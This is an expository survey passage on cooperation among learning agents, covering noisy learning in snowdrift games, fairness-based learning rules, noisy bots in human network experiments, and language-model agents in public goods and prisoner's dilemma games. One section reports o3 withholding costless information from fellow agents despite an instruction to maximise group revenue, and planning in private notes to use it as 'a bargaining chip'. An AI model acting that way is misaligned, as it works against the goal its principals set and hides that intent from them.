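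Norms can also be harmful, and Leibo and colleagues accept that harmful ones can last, since nothing in how norms arise requires them to be fair or efficient. One agent that breaks a bad norm changes little, because everyone else keeps setting the old example. But Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues in which a minority of about 25 per cent was enough to bring a whole group over to its convention. A company with thousands of copies of the same agent in one market might reach that share, and could spread a bad norm as easily as a good one.

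An agent that considers only what is usual has no grounds for refusing to join a cartel in a market full of cartels, and by joining, it sets another example for others to follow. Norms are easier to correct when they are separate constraints. For example, the designer of the vending agent can stop requiring the agent to keep price-fixing deals while still requiring it to pay promised refunds.

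## Noisy choice as a strategic advantage

An agent can get better terms by committing, because others adapt to what it will not change. It can sometimes also get better terms just by responding to payoffs less reliably than its partner does. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026) worked out how this happens between two players who learn a game by playing it repeatedly, in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*.

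### A snowdrift game between unequal learners

At each step of the model, one player, chosen at random, reconsiders its move. It compares its present payoff, π, with π′, the payoff that the other move would have brought against the partner's present move. It then switches with probability

φ = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(π′ − π)))

This is logit choice between two actions, where β is the player's sensitivity to payoffs. The player does not consider how its partner will respond, whatever the value of β.

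In Couto and colleagues' snowdrift example, shovelling alone is hardly worth the effort:

| Own move | Other shovels | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Shovel | 1 | 0.1 |
| Wait | 1.5 | 0 |

Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other does the shovelling. If both have the same β, the four outcomes (both shovel, only the first does, only the second does, nobody does) occur in the ratio

exp(−0.5β) : 1 : 1 : exp(−0.1β)

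At β = 2 this is 0.37 : 1 : 1 : 0.82, so the drivers are in one of the two equilibria in 63 per cent of rounds, compared with 91 per cent at β = 16. The more sensitive pair also earns more, averaging 0.727 each compared with 0.618.

When one driver has a β of 2 and the other a β of 16, however, the less sensitive driver earns more than its partner. The probabilities of switching show why:

| Driver's position | Payoff now | Payoff after switching | Switches at β = 2 | Switches at β = 16 |
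|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shovels alone | 0.1 | 0 | 45% | 17% |
| Waits while the other shovels | 1.5 | 1 | 27% | 0.03% |
| Nobody shovels | 0 | 0.1 | 55% | 83% |
| Both shovel | 1 | 1.5 | 73% | 99.97% |

Suppose the noisy driver is shovelling alone. Stopping would lower its payoff by only 0.1, so when it reconsiders, it stops with probability 1/(1 + e^0.2), or 0.45. If it stops, nobody is shovelling, and the sensitive driver is more likely to take over, because it starts with probability 0.83 when its turn comes, compared with only 0.55 for the noisy driver.

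The opposite change is less common. When the noisy driver is waiting, it would lose 0.5 by joining in, so it joins in only 27 per cent of the time. Over many rounds, it spends 42 per cent of the time waiting while its partner shovels and 35 per cent shovelling alone.

Too much noise removes the advantage. Against the same partner, a driver that always tossed a coin would earn only 0.61, because it would leave its good position as readily as its bad one.

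### Who pays for the advantage

The average payoffs for each combination follow from the same switching rule:

| Own β | Partner's β = 2 | Partner's β = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.735 |
| 16 | 0.628 | 0.727 |

A driver that lowers its β from 16 to 2 against a sensitive partner gains about 0.01 in payoff. The partner's payoff falls from 0.727 to 0.628, a loss about ten times as large as the noisy driver's gain. The pair earns 6 per cent less in total because there are more rounds in which nobody shovels.

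Max Planck Society's *When noisy decision-making becomes a strategic advantage* compares the result to a shared office kitchen. People who respond less to the benefit of a clean kitchen clean it less often, so their more responsive colleagues end up doing the work. Psychologists call a similar effect "strategic incompetence". A driver with a β of 2 acts exactly like one with a β of 16 whose payoffs are all an eighth as large, so a partner can't tell from the driver's choices whether it learns noisily or cares less about the outcome.

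The example also doesn't show that a noisy agent beats an instrumentally rational one. The driver with a β of 16 is sensitive to payoffs but short-sighted, since it treats its partner's move as fixed. A driver that foresaw the partner's reaction could refuse to shovel. The partner would then shovel 83 per cent of the time, and the stubborn driver would earn about 1.25, compared with the noisy driver's 0.735, while the partner would earn about 0.08. A designer who cares only about the agent's payoff, and knows that its partner will adapt, should prefer commitment over noise. However, two stubborn drivers would earn nothing, while two noisy ones would still earn 0.618 each.

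### When sensitivity evolves

Couto and colleagues then let β evolve. Players in a large population meet at random and learn as before. Those with higher average payoffs have more offspring, who inherit their parent's β, occasionally with a small mutation. The population starts at β = 0, so at first everyone chooses at random.

In the snowdrift example, β rises to 5.58 and stays there because neither a noisier nor a more sensitive newcomer can do better. Couto and colleagues found such a stopping point in every snowdrift game where a player loses less by abandoning the bad position than by abandoning the good one. In this example, the losses are 0.1 and 0.5, respectively.

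The stopping point isn't good for the population, so choosing a sensitivity has become something like a social dilemma. When everyone has a β of 5.58, the average payoff is 0.631. It would be 0.727 if everyone had a β of 16, and 0.65 even if everyone chose by coin toss.

In most versions of the prisoner's dilemma, β rises without limit because the more sensitive of two players defects more often and earns more. Average payoffs fall as the whole population learns to defect. The exceptions are games in which defecting against a cooperator brings only a small gain. In these games, a player who occasionally cooperates makes its partner more likely to cooperate too, and this benefit can outweigh the payoff the player gives up.

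In the stag hunt, a population can split into one group that chooses almost at random and another that nearly always picks the best reply. In Couto and colleagues' example, β first rises to 3.01, at which point both noisier and more sensitive newcomers do better than the residents, and the population divides. The split happens only if hunting hares is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to hunt either animal. Two sensitive hunters then usually settle for hares, but a noisy hunter sometimes goes for the stag anyway, which gives a sensitive partner a reason to join in. The split benefits the population as well as the individuals, unlike noise in the snowdrift game.

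These results depend on how the players learn. Couto and colleagues repeated the analysis with four other learning rules, including two kinds of reinforcement learning, in which players repeat actions that have worked well. The rules often produced quite different patterns for the same game. Under every rule, though, sensitivity stopped at a finite value in some games, most often those with more than one equilibrium, such as snowdrift and the stag hunt. Noise can therefore be an advantage under several learning rules, but a designer can't assume that the value 5.58, or even the direction of the effect, will hold for an agent that learns differently.

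Couto and colleagues also found all three patterns (a continual rise, a stopping point and a split) in three-player public goods games. All of the results come from models with no penalty for sensitivity. If careful comparison took time or computing power, noisier players would have an additional advantage.

### Learning rules that count the partner's payoff

An agent can also gain by changing what it tries to improve as it learns. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) compares two learning rules for players who meet the same partner repeatedly. Each player has a strategy that gives its probability of cooperating after each possible result of the last round, and the player occasionally considers a slightly different strategy. A selfish learner switches only if this raises its own payoff.

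The alternative is fairness-mediated team learning. A player using this rule accepts a new strategy sometimes for raising the two players' total payoff and sometimes for narrowing the gap between their payoffs. The larger the gap, the more often the player uses the second criterion.

McAvoy and colleagues first tried the rules in a prisoner's dilemma where a player can give up 1 point so that its partner gains 2. Two selfish learners that started with random strategies mostly ended in mutual defection, and reached mutual cooperation about 6 per cent of the time. When one of them used the fairness rule instead, most pairs learned to cooperate, even though the other was still selfish.

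Suppose both players begin by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so the fair learner looks for a higher total and starts to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its own payoff at first. But as it learns to cooperate only under some conditions, it may find a strategy that lets its selfish partner earn more by cooperating, and the partner then switches for that reason. If the partner exploits the fair learner instead, the gap between their payoffs grows and the fair learner focuses on closing it.

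The rule needs both tests. A learner that considered only the total tended to cooperate unconditionally while its selfish partner defected. One that considered only fairness reached equal but low payoffs.

McAvoy and colleagues also let successful learning rules spread through a population. Selfish learning won when players had only a few chances to revise their strategies before the model compared their payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it did better against either kind of partner when players had up to about 20 revisions. After about 60, the fairness rule did better against either, and it could spread even if only one player in 1,000 used it at first.

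With enough time to learn, the fairness rule also took over in the stag hunt and in snowdrift games where both players do better by always shovelling together than by taking turns. The payoffs in Couto and colleagues' example meet this condition, since shovelling together gives each player 1 and taking turns gives an average of 0.8. But unlike the noisy learners, McAvoy and colleagues' players can base their moves on the previous round. Selfish learning could survive in the remaining snowdrift games, where two selfish players usually reached an efficient result, though often an unfair one.

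Selection always acted on each player's own payoff, so the fairness rule spread because it raised the payoffs of the players who used it. The rule is more like the firefighting agents' weighted sums than like noise, because it changes what the agent tries to improve. The fair learner usually raised both players' payoffs, whereas the noisy driver gained slightly and its partner lost a lot.

McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma without knowing that their opponent was a program. One version of the program was generous, and another always kept a larger share for itself. Participants would have earned the most by cooperating fully with either version. At first, they cooperated in about 31 per cent of rounds. By the end, they cooperated with the generous program in 85 per cent of rounds but with the greedy one in only 33 per cent.

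This fits the idea that people will give up money to avoid an unfair result, but it doesn't show that they follow this particular learning rule. The difference between the two programs disappeared in a version where participants knew they were playing against a computer, so a designer can't assume that people will apply the same standard of fairness to an agent they recognise as a machine.

### Slightly random bots in human groups

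Noise can also help a whole group when its members all want the same result but can't find it. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested this with 4,000 people in 230 online games. Each game had a network of 20 positions. Every player chose one of three colours and could change it at any time, but could see only the colours of directly connected neighbours. The group had five minutes to reach a state in which no two neighbours had the same colour. Faster groups earned larger bonuses, up to $3 per player, and groups that failed earned none.

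A group can get stuck even if every player makes the best choice available. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) gives an example with six players and two colours, in which neighbours need different colours. Two middle players are neighbours, and each also has two outer neighbours. If both middle players are red and all the outer ones are green, the only conflict is between the two middle players. A middle player who switched to green would have two conflicts instead of one, so neither switches.

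If one outer player turns red by mistake, its middle neighbour has two red neighbours and one green one, so it switches to green. The remaining outer player on that side then turns red, which solves the network. The mistake temporarily creates an extra conflict, but without it the players would have stayed stuck. According to Jones and colleagues, players who start from random colours and always minimise their own conflicts get stuck in this network in 29 of every 120 cases.

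Shirado and Christakis replaced three of the 20 people with simple bots. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot chose the colour least common among its neighbours, unless it already had such a colour. Some bots did this every time, while others picked a colour at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent, a bot made a random choice about once every 15 seconds. The bots took the positions with the most neighbours, those with the fewest, or random ones. Shirado and Christakis ran 20 games for each combination of noise level and position, and 30 more with only human players.

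The study's supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, gives the results for every combination. The table shows the share of games solved and the median time, with unsolved games counted as 300 seconds.

| Bots' position | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most neighbours | 60%, 171 s | 85%, 103 s | 50%, 298 s |
| Fewest neighbours | 50%, 267 s | 65%, 159 s | 70%, 71 s |
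| Random | 45%, 300 s | 55%, 269 s | 50%, 297 s |
| No bots (all human) | 67%, 232 s | – | – |

Only the groups with central bots at 10 per cent noise did significantly better than the all-human groups. These bots cut the median time by 56 per cent and helped most in networks with few possible solutions. Shirado and Christakis also ran games in which they fixed the colours of three central positions to match a known solution. These groups solved 90 per cent of their games, which was not significantly different from the groups with noisy bots, although the bots knew only their neighbours' colours.

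Central bots without noise reduced the number of conflicts, but the remaining conflicts lasted longer, partly because the people around the bots also became less willing to try a different colour. With 30 per cent noise, the central bots unsettled the whole network, and even players far from them made more errors. With 10 per cent noise, people in central positions experimented more and those at the edge less. Conflicts also ended sooner between people who had no direct contact with a bot.

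The evidence that 10 per cent noise is best is weaker than the headline result suggests. Shirado and Christakis compared nine kinds of bot with the human groups, and the successful combination had a *p*-value of 0.015, above the threshold of about 0.0056 that a strict correction for nine comparisons would require. The result narrowly passes, with a *p*-value of 0.005, in an analysis that adjusts for how hard each network was. Bots with 30 per cent noise and few neighbours had the fastest median time, but their results varied so much that they could have been due to chance. Noise of 30 per cent clearly gave no benefit in the centre, but the experiment was too small to tell whether it helped at the edge.

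In a further 20 games with 340 new participants, the players knew which of their neighbours were bots. These games took about 50 seconds longer than those with hidden bots. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few games it could still be real. People were less satisfied with noisier neighbours, and they preferred the bots without noise even though the bots with 10 per cent noise helped the group more.

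### Later tests and limits

Jones and colleagues followed up the experiment with simulations in which every player was a program. The best amount of noise depended on the network. When players had about 20 neighbours each, randomness only made results worse. Networks of 50 players with about two neighbours each did best when many players occasionally chose at random. In equally sparse networks of 500, no amount of noise worked well if players chose at random regardless of their situation, because someone was nearly always making a mistake. The human groups had played on small networks with an average of 3.7 neighbours, so the amount of noise that worked best for them may not suit a large organisation.

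The simulations also suggest a better-targeted relaxation, in which some agents chose at random only when they had a conflict they could not resolve by changing colour. This required more agents to be capable of random choice, but high levels of noise did less damage because agents without conflicts kept their colours.

Random bots made no clear difference in a word-search task reported in *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups* (Ueshima, Jones and Christakis, 2024). Groups of 15 people searched for a high-scoring word among 20,000 nouns, guided by the scores of their own and their neighbours' guesses. Two bots passed words between distant parts of the network. The random bots chose these words at random from their neighbours' guesses. Bots that instead passed on the guess most similar to the others helped somewhat in the easier versions of the task.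 The study differs from the colour experiment because its random bots shared existing guesses and did not try anything new.

### Getting unstuck and getting one's way

Randomness helps the colour bots and the noisy driver in different ways. A colour conflict is bad for everyone in the group, so a mistake that frees a stuck group can help everyone. The noisy hunter does something similar when it leads its partner away from hares. In the snowdrift example, both equilibria have a total payoff of 1.6. Noise affects which driver does the work, and it also adds rounds in which neither does.

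This difference affects how long an agent should stay noisy. A group that has escaped a bad equilibrium no longer needs noise and may do better without it. The noisy driver, however, has to remain less sensitive than its partner to keep its advantage. If the partner becomes equally noisy, both earn 0.618, less than two sensitive drivers would.

Noise does not solve every social dilemma. In most versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates by mistake loses points, and its partner still has no reason to cooperate. *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* describes bots that instead raised cooperation by separating people from uncooperative group members and bringing cooperators together.

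In many practical problems, people must find a solution while competing over who makes the sacrifices it requires. Gächter (2017), in *Occasional errors can benefit coordination*, notes that the colour game did not test what happens when people have local incentives as well as a common goal. A firm in a supply chain, for example, may profit from its present arrangement with a neighbouring firm and refuse to change it, even if the change would make the whole chain work better. If the colour game had paid players for every second they had no conflict with a neighbour, a bot's random choice would have cost its neighbours money. They might have changed colour to help the group, or only because the bot was less likely to give way.

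## Less reasoning and less memory in language-model agents

The designer of a language-model agent can limit how much it reasons and remembers without adding noise. Many models can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers train reasoning models to do this at length. The designer can limit these steps or switch them off. An agent's memory is often a record of earlier events that a program pastes into its prompt. The designer can shorten this record, much as the formal forgetful agent keeps only its latest percepts.

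### Thinking before giving

Li and Shirado had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play a single round of their four-player public goods game, with 100 trials in each condition. When it answered immediately, it contributed its points in 96 per cent of trials. In other conditions, it first worked through the problem in steps. Five or six steps cut contributions by about 60 per cent, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33 per cent of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

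The last step in Li and Shirado's five-step reasoning example tells the model to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". GPT-4o may have contributed less because it gave itself a selfish goal, rather than because it reasoned for longer. Other kinds of reasoning can help. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) found in *Playing repeated games with large language models* that GPT-4 scored better and coordinated more successfully with a "social chain-of-thought", in which it predicts the other player's move before choosing its own.

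Li and Shirado also compared models with and without built-in reasoning. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

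Only the last row compares one model with its reasoning off and on, and it shows by far the smallest drop among the models that cooperated to begin with. In the other rows, the two models also differ in their training. DeepSeek-V3 seldom cooperated even without reasoning, and Claude cooperated even when it reasoned at length, so long reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for defection.

In a second experiment, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds in groups of four, in every possible mix, without telling the models how many rounds there would be. Groups of four GPT-4o agents ended with 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents with 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners because it kept more of its own points and still received a share of the pot. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, while o1 contributed somewhat more. In groups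 with two of each, contributions ended below 50 per cent.

An agent switched from GPT-4o to o1 would have earned more than its partners, but it could still have earned less than before, because groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. OpenAI has since replaced both models with newer ones, so these figures are weak evidence of how current systems would play.

### More effort, more punishment

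Some reasoning models have an effort setting, which allows a closer comparison. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used three settings of OpenAI's o3-mini in a public goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, an agent joined one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally among the group's members. In one group, members could then spend more tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent gave the other agent one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment.

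Models without built-in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. Within o3-mini, however, more effort went with higher average contributions:

| o3-mini's effort | Tokens contributed | Payoff per round | Payoff without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| High | 12.6 | 37.0 | 47.5 |

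The last column follows from the rules. An agent that contributes nothing and takes no part in sanctions ends the round with 40 tokens. Each token in the pot adds 0.6 to the total, a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, and a punishment destroys four. At high effort, the agents contributed enough to earn 47.5 tokens each but lost more than 10 of them through punishment, which left them with less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

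The averages don't show a split at high effort, where agents contributed at least 15 tokens in 66 per cent of decisions but five or fewer in 30 per cent. Such free-riding made up only 7 per cent of decisions at low effort and did not occur at medium effort. The agents also wasted more on punishment as their effort rose. The pattern is uncertain because contributions at high effort varied widely. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also deliberately gave the agents no goal, so the results can't show how well agents achieve an assigned one.

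### How much of the past to remember

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested limited recall with seven openly available models. Copies of each model played one another for up to 500 rounds in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price and both receive the lower one, with a bonus for the player who named it and an equal penalty for the other. Both do well if they name the highest price, but each is tempted to go just below the other. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to give a trustee money that will grow, and the trustee decides whether to share the proceeds.

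Each agent could see the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. Liu and colleagues prompted it to aim for the highest long-term reward and to reason before choosing, and told it that another round was 99 per cent likely. They ran every combination three times. The table shows average cooperation for some of the combinations.

| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
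| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 99% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prisoner's dilemma | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 73% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, traveller's dilemma | 35% | 0.4% | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveller's dilemma | 26% | 98% | 89% | 35% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1% | 0.1% | 51% | 32% | 10% |

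Cooperation fell as the record of past rounds grew longer in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and Liu and colleagues class the other ten as immune. Removing the memory was usually a mistake, because an agent that can't see the last round can't return a favour or respond to a betrayal. The best memory length also varied. In the traveller's dilemma, Llama-4-Scout hardly ever cooperated with one round of memory but almost always did with two.

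Long records also made some results vary widely between runs. With 40 rounds of memory, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34 per cent of the time in the traveller's dilemma, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across three runs. That means it mostly cooperated in one run and hardly ever in the other two, so an average like this is a poor guide to what an agent will do in a particular run.

Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced all except the last two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the length of the record was not itself the problem. An old defection apparently gives the agent a reason to retaliate for as long as it stays in the record. Forgetting helps because it removes that reason, but it also removes evidence that a partner can't be trusted. An agent with an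 invented record would have even less protection against a partner that regularly cheated.

This disadvantage appears when only one agent has a short memory. In trust games between an agent with two rounds of memory and one with 80, the agent with the short memory cooperated more, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout. In public goods games with three players, a single GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short memory cooperated 33 percentage points more than its two partners. A player who contributes more than the others in a public goods game earns less than they do, though Liu and colleagues describe the agent's continued cooperation as resilience.

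When models did not write out their reasoning, a long record of past rounds generally affected their cooperation less. In one game with 80 rounds of memory, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time without reasoning and 6.9 per cent of the time with it. This is an extreme case, because Liu and colleagues picked for each model the game in which it did worst. They suggest that when a model is asked to explain its choice, much of the explanation lists past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

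Liu and colleagues also restored cooperation without reducing memory or reasoning. They trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game, selected for their style rather than the move they led to. With 80 rounds of memory, the model's cooperation rose from 50 to 99.9 per cent in that game, from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game and from 17 to 96 per cent in the traveller's dilemma. The model may simply have learned to cooperate, because 98 per cent of the selected examples ended in cooperation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think the improvement in games it had not trained on makes mere copying less likely. Because these results come from play between copies of the model, they don't show whether such a cooperative agent would still stand up to a cheat.

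Shortening an agent's memory in these games often does not relax its rationality, because the agent can serve its assigned goal better with less memory. The designers set long-term reward as the goal, and Gemma's reward in the trust game fell from 8.59 with two rounds of memory to 5.19 with 80. By contrast, an agent that contributes in a single round of the public goods game because it has not reasoned about the choice gives up points it could have kept.

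### Defection as the right answer

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models almost always defect in one-shot games, whether or not they reason. They tested six models in the same four kinds of game. The recent ones were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning on or off. GPT-4o, the only older model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games but only about 20 per cent of the time in the public goods game, where Li and Shirado had recorded 96 per cent.

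Tewolde and colleagues' evidence about models that don't reason comes only from Gemini with its reasoning off. They prompted every other model to reason step by step, including Qwen3-30B, which they count as further evidence that models defect without reasoning.

The prompt also told every model to maximise its own points. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with that goal should keep its points, so these models answered correctly. Making an agent reason less might make it answer wrongly more often, but if a designer wants it to give points away, changing the goal in the prompt is more direct.

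*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) examines, among other things, how far such instructions change behaviour. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, there is a probability *p* that a catastrophe destroys everything they have kept. If the players share the burden equally, each contributes 20 units to reach the target and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each can expect to keep 40 × (1 − *p*). For players who want the highest average payoff, the target is therefore worth reaching only if *p* is above one half, and contributions achieve nothing when *p* is zero.

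Huynh and colleagues first used a prompt that described the pool as a climate account and gave the player no goal. Another version used neutral wording and told the player that only its own final payoff mattered. The table shows how much the average player contributed when all six players were copies of the same model.

| Model | No risk, no goal stated | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
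|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Four of the five models contributed even when there was no catastrophe to prevent. Neutral wording alone made little difference, but stating the goal stopped most of these needless contributions. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little when the risk was low to contributing a full share when it was high. A very cautious player might contribute a full share at a 10 per cent risk, because a catastrophe would leave it with nothing, but caution can't explain contributing when there is no risk.

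When asked separately whether contributing or keeping would earn more at a given risk, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly. Yet their contributions hardly changed with the risk, even though their answers did. Their apparent cooperation in these games may be a habit of contributing an equal share, which happens to suit the group when the risk is high.

Such habits are not always good for partners. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units per round for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but five copies with one Qwen agent did so in only 11 of 30 games. Grok had the opposite fault. With five partners who always contributed 4 units, it added an average of 16.2 units per game after the group had reached the target.

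Qwen and Grok were also the two models that Huynh and colleagues explicitly ran in versions without a reasoning mode. Across all levels of risk, their groups lost 57 and 80 per cent of the best possible payoff, while the other three lost between 21 and 26 per cent. The models come from different companies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, but it shows that an agent can skip long deliberation and still greatly reduce its group's payoff. Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the goal and did not test an instruction to maximise the group's payoff.

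### Help that costs nothing

Language-model agents instructed to help the group do not always do so, even when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information and tasks that each required four pieces. Over 20 rounds, the agents could ask one another for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks. An agent that sent a piece kept its own copy and incurred no penalty. Every agent's prompt included an instruction to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

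A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking for what it needed, answering every request and submitting immediately. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent as many, o3-mini 50 per cent and the more capable o3 only 17 per cent. Across all eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16, but with so few models the true correlation could be strongly positive or fairly strongly negative.

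Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to find out whether an agent was unwilling to cooperate or unable to. When the program answered every request, o3 reached 95 per cent of the maximum, so it could evidently ask for information and submit tasks. When the program made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15 per cent. In its private notes, o3 often planned to withhold information and called one piece "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, contained no such plans.

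Yadav and colleagues also class o3-mini as unwilling, because it reached only 17 per cent when the program made the requests. But it had reached 50 per cent without help, and in those runs it answered 95 per cent of the requests it received. The automated requests may have confused or overloaded it, so its low score is not clear evidence that it was unwilling.

An agent gained nothing by withholding information, and doing so worked against the goal in its instructions, so the "calculated greed" of the public goods game can't explain o3's behaviour. Better reasoning about that goal would have led o3 to share, as Gemini did. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, worked best for o3 and nearly tripled its output. An explicit instruction to ask, send and submit raised o3's output by 83 per cent and doubled GPT-5-mini's.

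Yadav and colleagues also hid information from the agents, including their own earlier thoughts and the other agents' earnings. GPT-5-mini's output rose by 49 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15 per cent. The experiment can't separate the effect of forgetting from the effect of not seeing the others' earnings, but the results are another reason to doubt that one memory limit would suit every model.

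### Training as the cause

If reasoning caused defection, switching it off should restore cooperation. This happened in some of Liu and colleagues' games, but switching off reasoning made no real difference to Gemini 3 Flash in one-shot games. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. A model might then have learned the conclusions such reasoning usually reaches, and give them without writing out the steps.

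Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but other evidence also points to training. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models behaved similarly in competitive and coordination games, but how much they cooperated varied by developer and by model generation. The Mistral experiment shows more directly that further training can change how a model plays while it still reasons and remembers.

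A designer who uses another company's model usually can't retrain it so thoroughly, and its behaviour may change with the next version. A reasoning limit that made one version more generous might not have that effect on the next.

### Changing the game

Tewolde and colleagues instead left the models selfish and changed the rules so that a selfish agent would have a reason to cooperate. They compared four ways of doing this, which are easiest to follow in the prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 200 points if both give and 100 if both keep.

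- **Repetition.** The same two players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and see what both did in the last three. Suppose each gives until the other keeps, and then keeps for good. An agent that always gives can expect five rounds at 200 points, or 1,000 in total. One that keeps from the start gets 300 once and then 100 per round, or 700 in total.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see how a new partner has behaved towards others. In a fuller version, they also see how those others had behaved.
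- **Mediation.** Players may let a mediator choose for them, and everyone knows its plan in advance. For example, it might give for both players if both delegate, but keep for a player who delegates alone. If one player has delegated, the other gets 200 points by delegating too and only 100 by refusing and keeping.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. If anyone who keeps must pay the other player 150 points, giving becomes the better choice whatever the other player does, just as it does under a fine of that size.

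For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a plan, and the agents voted on which to use. The players also had to accept the contract. Tewolde and colleagues proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of the four mechanisms if another round is likely enough in the repeated games and the reputation records are full enough. But universal defection is also still an equilibrium, so the proof does not establish which equilibrium the agents will reach.

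The table combines the results of all four dilemmas. A score of 0 per cent is what players earn if everyone defects, and 100 per cent is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The second column shows the result after a simulated population repeatedly shifted towards the models that earned the most.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | – |
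| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without repetition, mediation or contracts, selection removes the more generous models and lowers everyone's payoffs. When one of these mechanisms is available, selection removes the models that use it badly. The near-perfect scores after selection therefore come from a change in which models remain, and don't show that any model learned to cooperate.

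GPT-4o, the most generous model in the unchanged games, did worst under all three of these mechanisms, scoring 24 per cent with mediators and 45 per cent with contracts. It sometimes recognised the best action but chose at random to stay unpredictable. Generosity in a single round was evidently a poor predictor of whether a model would cooperate when cooperation was in its interest.

Gemini 3 Flash scored much the same with and without reasoning. Under repetition, it earned 63 per cent with reasoning and 65 per cent without it. Under mediation, it earned 87 per cent with reasoning and 85 per cent without it. For this model, switching from repetition to mediation made far more difference than turning reasoning on or off.

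Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, also found that language models do well in repeated games. In prisoner's dilemma tournaments against 240 well-known strategies, they matched and sometimes beat the best of them. The models tended to start by cooperating, responded to betrayal and were ready to forgive. Tewolde and colleagues' results under repetition hardly changed whether the agents saw two, three or four past rounds. This is consistent with the memory experiment, where many of the largest losses came with records of ten rounds or more.

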